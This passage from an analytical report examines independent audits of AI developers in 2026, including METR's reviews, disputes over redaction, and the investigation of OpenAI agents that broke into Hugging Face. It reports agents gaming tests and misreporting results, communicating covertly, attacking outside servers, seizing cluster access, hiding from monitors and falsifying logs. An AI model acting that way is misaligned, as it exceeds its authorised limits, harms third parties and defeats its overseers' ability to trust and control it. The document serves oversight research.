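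Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

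### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project could work only from published documents. The most important was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company rates a model's dangerous abilities and what safeguards each rating requires. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but was treating it as high, "activating the associated safeguards".

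OpenAI listed measures such as safety training, automated monitoring and limits on who could use the advanced features. The Midas Project did not dispute that OpenAI had some safeguards. According to Fortune, it alleged that the framework also required protection against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added this protection before the release. The Midas Project said the company had therefore violated California's AI safety law, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

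OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to work independently for a long time, Fortune reported. The two readings are easy to state:

- The Midas Project: a high cybersecurity rating → extra safeguards
- OpenAI: a high cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy → extra safeguards

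OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the system card. The Midas Project maintained in a later article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that the high rating should have been enough to trigger the safeguards. It also pointed to a sentence in the system card's introduction where OpenAI wrote about activating safeguards without mentioning a second condition.

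OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can hack but needs constant direction is less likely to cause trouble on its own than one that can work alone for days. But OpenAI published its clarification together with the model, so the clarification is poor evidence of what the company meant when it wrote the rule. Contract lawyers often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, and there is a good case for treating safety promises the same way, since a developer could otherwise benefit from writing them vaguely.

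Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, it would still need to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card's introduction describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That doesn't prove the model met OpenAI's definition of autonomy, but an auditor would want to see the definition, the test results and the date of the decision, which the Midas Project had no way to demand.

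California's authorities do not appear to have published any finding on the charge. A similar argument began in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that the internal model involved seemed to meet the framework's still higher "critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, he said, the framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, agreed. As in February, outsiders could read the rule but needed evidence held by OpenAI to apply it.

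### What an auditor needs to answer a rebuttal

A developer's objection can be correct without invalidating the finding, as with Amazon's complaint about the outdated version of its face software. Auditors can prepare for common rebuttals by keeping the right records from the start.

| The developer's objection | Example | What the auditor should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | Anthropic told METR that a published test score was probably too high | The full answers, the settings and the scoring rules, so that either side can recalculate the result |
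| The version is out of date | Amazon said that it had since updated Rekognition | The exact version, the test date, the date the developer received the results, and any re-test |
| The standard means something else | OpenAI said that its framework had a second condition | A dated copy of the standard, the auditor's reading of it from before the test, and examples of how the developer applied it earlier |
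| Confidential evidence contradicts the finding | Anthropic privately explained a change in how often Claude refused certain tasks | A dated note of what the auditor saw, the finding before and after, and permission to tell readers that private evidence changed it |

The score in the first row came from a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

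Disputes over what a standard means are the easiest to prevent. If the auditor sends the developer its reading of each rule before testing, the developer has to agree or object while neither side knows the result. OpenAI might still have insisted on its second condition, but it would have done so before it knew that the condition would excuse this release.

Confidential evidence is the hardest to handle, because readers can't check it. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR labelled each objection that private correspondence had settled. Sometimes it could also describe the evidence in enough detail for readers to judge whether its decision was reasonable. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks to see whether they rewarded a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks by hand, and METR reduced its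 objection from significant to minor.

The last example in the table gives readers much less information. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. After Anthropic explained privately, METR withdrew the objection without publishing the explanation. The label shows that METR was satisfied, but readers can't judge whether the explanation would have satisfied them.

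### Early correction and undue influence

Letting developers respond before publication clearly improved METR's reviews. These exchanges revealed the training pressure that Anthropic had called negligible, the survey response that wasn't a "no", and the problems with the side-task experiments. The Midas Project could have benefited from a similar exchange with OpenAI, since seeing the autonomy tests might have strengthened its charge or led it to drop the charge.

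But a reviewer who spends weeks in a company's Slack channel may become too easy to persuade. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

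METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn 2026 assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it did receive free use of the company's models. The lack of payment removes the most obvious motive for leniency, but it doesn't answer Gyges's complaint, which is about friendships as well as power. In each of its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. That agreement doesn't show whether METR was lenient, because a strict reviewer would also have agreed if the risk was low.

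METR's objections are better evidence of its independence. METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. Both findings were unwelcome, and METR published them while Anthropic still had some power over the text. This makes it unlikely that METR was just repeating what the company wanted. It doesn't rule out subtler influence, such as METR grading an issue as minor when someone with no ties to Anthropic would have called it significant.

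Publishing the reviews of both drafts, as METR did for Opus 4.6, is a good safeguard against this because anyone can judge whether each objection was dropped for a good reason. The pilot review gave only the number of issues before and after, so its readers could not judge this. An auditor could go further by saving a dated copy of its findings before the developer sees them, then publishing a reason for any finding it later withdraws or downgrades.

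The exchange over Opus 4.6 took place before METR published. But Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished, so none of the corrections could affect the decision to release it.

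## METR's Frontier Risk Report and the right to publish

While METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, it was also running an assessment not tied to any model release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, but each could keep its own confidential information out of it. By the autumn, developers and evaluators were arguing over how far that power should go.

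### Four companies and one question

METR set out to assess companies instead of individual models. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, it had argued that testing models before their public release is an inadequate way to manage risk. A developer can use a model on its own code and research long before customers see it, and may never release some models.

The question was whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR split this into three parts, as a detective might:

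- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

Each part requires different access. An auditor can test the model's abilities by using it, but needs to read its written reasoning to look for signs of motive. Opportunity depends on what the company monitors, which only the company can explain.

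Each company therefore let METR use its most capable internal models at the time and read their raw reasoning. They also told METR how staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. METR also drew on its own tests of public models, on published documents and on the results of an earlier exercise in which one of its staff had tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring.

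METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### 44 incidents, two of them from company files

As evidence of what agents actually do, METR collected cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. It left out tests designed to provoke such behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, and METR updates it as it finds more.

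| Source | Incidents | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of the models that companies shared | 18 | METR's transcripts of these cases |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic's published descriptions |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI's published descriptions |
| Companies in the exercise, anonymously | 2 | METR's account, without the company's name |

Although METR had unusual access, the companies told it about only two incidents that they had not already made public. METR mostly relied on public reports, many of which gave little detail. It wrote that it could not rule out "much more severe incidents" that the companies had withheld or failed to catch. An auditor could reduce this uncertainty by drawing a random sample from each company's logs instead of letting the company choose what to share.

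The table is also a poor guide to which company has the worst agents. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, while Google and Meta supplied none. METR included every incident it found described in enough detail, so a company that published nothing would have had no public incidents in the table.

The 18 incidents from METR's own tests can't show how common misbehaviour is either. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and chose the most interesting after a "quick and ad-hoc review". The incidents show what an agent can do, but calculating a rate requires the number of attempts and a consistent rule for counting incidents.

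METR scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and what it did to hide this (deception). For example, an agent asked to speed up a program would be overreaching if it edited the speed test so that the slow program passed. It would be deceptive if it then reported that it had made the program faster.

Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 scored overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover.

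Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had applied it.

That conclusion has a selection problem, because an agent that had erased the evidence of its actions would be much less likely to appear on the list. It may also have quickly become outdated, as METR warned on 6 October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

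Using Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader raises another difficulty, because seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card. But the grader could move an incident only within its tier, and METR published the scoring rules, the prompts and every score, so anyone who suspects that the scores favour Claude can repeat the grading with another model.

### Redaction without a veto

After its tests, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, without asking for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

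Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the developer for approval. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 shows what a developer may want removed. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a forum comment. They covered details and wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. Sato said none affected METR's conclusions.

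A right of redaction gives a company less power over a report than editorial control does. Suppose METR learns that a company's monitoring software reads only 60% of what its agents do, and concludes that an agent could easily act unseen. With a right of redaction, the company can remove the 60% figure, but METR can still publish its conclusion and say that a figure is missing. Readers then have less evidence than METR but know what METR thinks. With editorial control, the company can also change the conclusion to "monitoring is extensive" or stop the report, so readers can't tell whose opinion a published report contains.

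The four companies had only the right of redaction, but the terms gave them other kinds of influence, which METR described in unusual detail. Any company could leave before it had approved the use of its confidential information, and METR promised not to disclose that it had taken part. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a damning private report, the public report could look the same as it does now. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. Even if no company left, the possibility gave METR a reason to avoid upsetting them.

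METR also decided which redactions to tell readers about. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without the report noting it, and readers can't check METR's judgement that these weren't highly relevant.

METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the terms and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". A careful auditor would drop such a claim anyway. The reluctance to contest redactions is more worrying, because it could have kept sound evidence from readers.

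METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help in judging whether Google or Meta supervises its agents better, even though METR studied both. Avoiding comparisons may have made it easier for rivals to take part, but it removed the competitive pressure that Gender Shades created by naming three companies side by side.

One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is a fair description of a voluntary exercise. METR's best response was to publish its concessions so that readers could take them into account.

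### Measuring the report against an audit card

A standard form would make such disclosures depend less on an auditor's candour. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed one after surveying 25 earlier works on AI evaluation. They wanted auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. They also listed six kinds of background information that a report should give.

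They then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid, had the lowest average, at 0.15, and only three of the 20 reports included any information about it. Access and resources had the next lowest, at 0.35.

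Three of the reports were METR's. They averaged between 0.78 and 0.89, and all three scored 0 on integrity. These scores measure only what a report discloses, so a bad evaluation could score well if the report described it fully.

Many people will read only the executive summary of the Frontier Risk Report. Judged against the same six items, the summary is stronger on integrity but still has gaps.

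| Audit card item | What METR stated | What the summary leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | METR, and how its ties to the companies affected its work | The staff's expertise and background |
| What they evaluated | Internal agents at four companies, over four weeks, for one kind of risk | A firm date for the next assessment |
| How they evaluated it | Means, motive and opportunity, judged from tests and company information | The methods of the individual tests |
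| Access and resources | Internal models, raw reasoning and confidential information | Staff time, budget and any differences in access between companies |
| Integrity | Silent exit, redaction rights and METR's reluctance to contest redactions | How these four companies came to take part |
| Review and communication | The companies' comments on a draft, and the kinds of change METR made | Any review by an independent expert |

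METR says elsewhere that it accepts no compensation for any of this work. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines. An audit card should also name the main donors, since they could have interests of their own.

Under Staufer and colleagues' description of integrity, an auditor could report on it fully without saying who had the power to block the report or cut parts of it. The form would be more useful with a line for that.

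### Promises in September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they would welcome embedded evaluators.

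The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, answered with an open letter on 18 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports its main conditions:

- Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They can take concerns to the board and other governing bodies.
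- They are free to publish their results.
- The company does not retaliate against them.
- Each company brings in evaluators with different perspectives and specialities.

The last condition could help protect the others. A company with only one evaluator can easily punish an unwelcome report by replacing the evaluator, while a company with several would have to explain why a particular one left. An evaluator with access to the board could also bring it findings that are too sensitive to publish.

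Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some coalition members might do this work themselves, so they had an interest in good terms, but most of the conditions would be just as useful to an evaluator outside the coalition. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also supported the idea of embedded evaluators.

The letter asked for freedom to publish results, but a result can be a one-line verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She thinks most of companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. On this view, an evaluator's main job is to produce new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Other scientists would still have to trust that the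 evaluator wasn't lying, but they could decide for themselves what the evidence meant.

Cotra expects three benefits. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, because they learn about one another's practices mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from speed, could join the debate over safety standards. And readers could tell a good evaluator from a lazy or overly friendly one.

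Cotra accepts some limits on publication. METR's own Hugging Face report describes its method but leaves out the prompts and code. An evaluator may omit details for lack of time or space, or to protect trade secrets, but should say which reason applies.

### What the companies wanted to protect

Reuters, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the discussions, reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take what they learned to a rival.

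This seems to conflict with the September promises, unless the companies wanted control only over confidential facts. Reuters' account doesn't make clear how much control they demanded. Reuters also reported that the discussions were changing quickly, so an early demand may not have been the companies' final position.

The companies have a reasonable case. In the spring, METR had seen the most capable internal models of four direct competitors, and a careless conversation could have revealed one company's valuable idea to another. METR also had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

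METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR tries to prevent leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even the developer's name is secret. These rules limit what most METR employees could leak, but a researcher who has seen one company's confidential information still knows it when starting work at another.

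One of two further protections the negotiators discussed was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked. An observer might catch someone copying a secret file, but would also learn what the evaluators were looking for and who was talking to them. An engineer who wanted to report a problem might well keep quiet with a colleague in the room. The evaluators could avoid some of these problems by letting the company log access to its files and interviewing staff in private.

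The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible precaution for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could prevent METR from repeating the four-company exercise. On 22 October, while some of its staff were still working at Anthropic, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research. An organisation-wide ban might have ruled out that kind of work.

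The hardest disputes are over facts that are both valuable to competitors and relevant to risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Suppose a new training method lets a company improve its models twice as fast. A rival would want to know the method, and the public would want to know how soon the company might have a model it can't control. An evaluator can publish the speed without the method, but then outsiders can't judge whether the improvement is likely to last.

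Secrecy can also be defended on safety grounds, because publishing such a method could help other developers move faster. But a company would want to hide the same facts for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell which reason prompted a redaction. Cotra wants competitors to learn from one another how to control AI. Both sides could accept that and still disagree about whether to publish information that helps a developer both control a model and build a better one.

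### The terms that Anthropic accepted

Two days after Reuters' report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but that some information must stay confidential because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

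Anthropic said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

In the next three weeks METR published work done under both the old and the new terms. The spring exercise is included for comparison.

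| Work | Could a company block it? | What could a company redact? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, spring 2026 | No, but a company could leave before approving any disclosure | Its own confidential information | Companies removed some details, and METR noted only redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, 20 October | Yes | Any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change |
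| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | No | Any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though it could have blocked it. It redacted a great deal from the assessment of research speed, which it had no power to block. The difference in access probably explains this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the team that assessed research speed also saw data on training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also means their reports can contain more that the company may want to redact.

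The veto could have affected the review even though it was never used. A reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a sentence before anyone objects, and a list of redactions would not show the change. If the company can only redact, the evaluator can still state an unwelcome conclusion and say that the company removed the evidence. The November terms let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the spring, METR did not mention smaller redactions.

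The November assessment shows how much readers can learn under these terms. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October, took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work.

On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

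Readers can see from these figures that "about twice as fast" is a rough estimate, and can prefer a different analysis. The cause of the acceleration is much harder to judge. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it but called this substantially uncertain. If AI caused most of the acceleration, better models could speed up research further. Gains from hiring more people or buying more computers might not compound in the same way.

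METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff on the assessment supported the main estimate, which suggests that even people who had seen the evidence did not all agree. Other scientists could be most useful when evidence is this hard to interpret, but they have only METR's descriptions of what is missing, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

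By November, METR had gained the right to publish its conclusions about Anthropic, while Anthropic still decided which confidential evidence readers could see. OpenAI's promise of editorial independence is less clear in practice, because METR has not yet carried out a risk assessment at OpenAI alone. The two exercises it lists are the four-company pilot and the autumn round at Anthropic. METR has published a proposal for how developers could work with it on future assessments, covering the models' goals, the company's ability to control them and the speed of automated research.

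METR's published terms do not provide for an independent party to settle disagreements between METR and a company over redactions. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the regulator sees whatever a platform has removed from its public audit report. An independent reader with similar access could check whether all of Anthropic's redactions were necessary while keeping the secrets private.

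## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study how its agents came to break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They had more evidence than anyone could read and very little time, and their agreement with OpenAI ruled out many of the most important questions.

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them with software packages, and roughly 700 of them went on to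 attack Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they went looking for clues about the scorer. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

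### Seven questions about the agents

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, joined them under a contract with METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions.

| Question | The investigators' answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, ran about 5% |
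| What instructions did the agents have? | To use only the intended flaw, with any other method counting as a failure |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | A day-by-day account, mostly of 8 to 13 July |
| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted information about the scorer, and they went on even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they hide what they were doing? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
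| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on projects that involved hundreds of agents |
| Did ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible |

OpenAI requested the last question, and there is good evidence for the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

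The agreement left out the obvious question of what in OpenAI's training had made the agents behave this way, and OpenAI answered it alone. It reported that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. OpenAI was candid in reporting this, but outsiders examined only the explanation involving a benchmark that other researchers had written, so readers have to take OpenAI's word for the one involving its own training.

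OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates exclude the agents' first message boards, which appeared in May, and the week after 13 July, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Platformer noted that OpenAI said very little about that takeover.

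The questions also left out the actions of OpenAI's staff. On 27 June, well within the agreed dates, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Eleven days later, agents set up the board on which they planned the attack. An accident investigator would want to know why the test was still running, but none of the seven questions covered this. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and OpenAI's planned repairs.

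METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also ask for ablation tests, in which the developer leaves out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones could give the public some basic facts sooner.

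At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts. They could not run the research model behind 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out some useful experiments. For example, nobody could give the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated, which would have been the best test of whether ExploitGym was to blame.

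### From two days on site to six

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each return changed the report substantially.

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more, and a full copy of the message board late on the last day | A draft that could not draw confident conclusions |
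| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to study the message board | Approximate times for the agents' actions, decoded files, and a first estimate of how much was missing |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events, the agents' large joint projects, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of the further data they wanted. They also offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

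On their second visit, the investigators measured how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They drew 15 messages about the attack at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true figure at roughly 30%. It then collected a much larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back. An auditor's request for more documents may be harder to refuse when it includes an estimate of how much is missing.

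If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed the falsified records and made a basic error in their report. They thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. An agent with that name had organised much of the cheating.

### How much of the activity they could see

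The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on how OpenAI selected the data. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That search favours agents in the middle of an attack over those that planned it or recruited others. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the main message board. This rule would miss any agent that took part without using that board.

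OpenAI's copy of the board, made on 20 July, contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. By then, agents had gained enough access to edit or delete entries. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so to any important extent, but could not rule it out. Agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package service. This figure seemed right to the investigators, but they did not check it carefully.

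To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search the dataset for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message or a script that had sent it. It found no author for the remaining message. The investigators concluded that their dataset included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, they thought the dataset captured only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

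A sample of 100 leaves some room for doubt. Suppose the dataset really included the authors of a share *c* of all the messages. The chance of drawing 100 messages and missing at most one author is:

*c*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × (1 − *c*) × *c*⁹⁹

If *c* were 95%, this chance would be about 3.7%. It falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval, when *c* is about 94.6%. The sample is therefore consistent with any coverage from about 94.6% to almost 100%. "Over 95%" is probably right, but "well over" is a little stronger than this sample alone can support. For the 93 exact matches, the same method gives a range of about 86% to 97%.

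If 1% of the 63,000 messages could not be matched to an author, about 630 would be unattributed. At 5.4%, the number would be about 3,400. Neither gap would much change an account of what the agents usually did, but either could hide something rare. For example, the investigators looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that had briefly considered it and none that had done it. With this coverage, they could be confident that such warnings were very uncommon, but not that no agent had tried to send one.

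The published results of the check also contain a small error, since the rows of the table add up to 101 messages instead of 100. The investigators may have counted one message twice. If there were actually two misses out of 100, the lower limit would fall to about 93%. The difference is minor, but readers would need the list of messages to determine the correct count.

A more serious problem was that the agents could alter some of the records about themselves. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts. The investigators found only obvious tests and saw no sign of anything more extensive, but a skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. An auditor of ordinary software can usually trust the log unless a person has interfered with it, but an auditor of capable agents needs to check the log against a second record that the agents can't reach. The message board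 partly served this purpose because the investigators could compare an agent's posts with its transcript, although agents might have been able to edit the board as well.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could not tell which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it.

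They solved this by looking for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by checking a computer's clock. They then assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced:

estimated time = first known time + (steps since then ÷ steps between the known times) × (time between the known times)

If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 400, the investigators placed step 200 at 10:10. This estimate is inaccurate when one step takes far longer than the others.

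To measure the error in their estimated times, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test understated the error because known times tend to come in clusters, and a time is easier to estimate when another known time is close to it. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes. The hour-by-hour account of the attack is therefore probably sound, but events a minute apart may be in the wrong order.

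### Reading the evidence with an OpenAI model

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if they had averaged only one million tokens (about 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read all 1,300.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free use of it, worth about $400,000, and by the last visit had raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators ran twelve searches across the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The model rated the passages it found from 1 to 5, and other AI agents wrote up the results in well over a thousand pages. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the searches.

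The model made mistakes that the investigators think a competent human would have avoided. One AI agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed several cases that the investigators found by other means.

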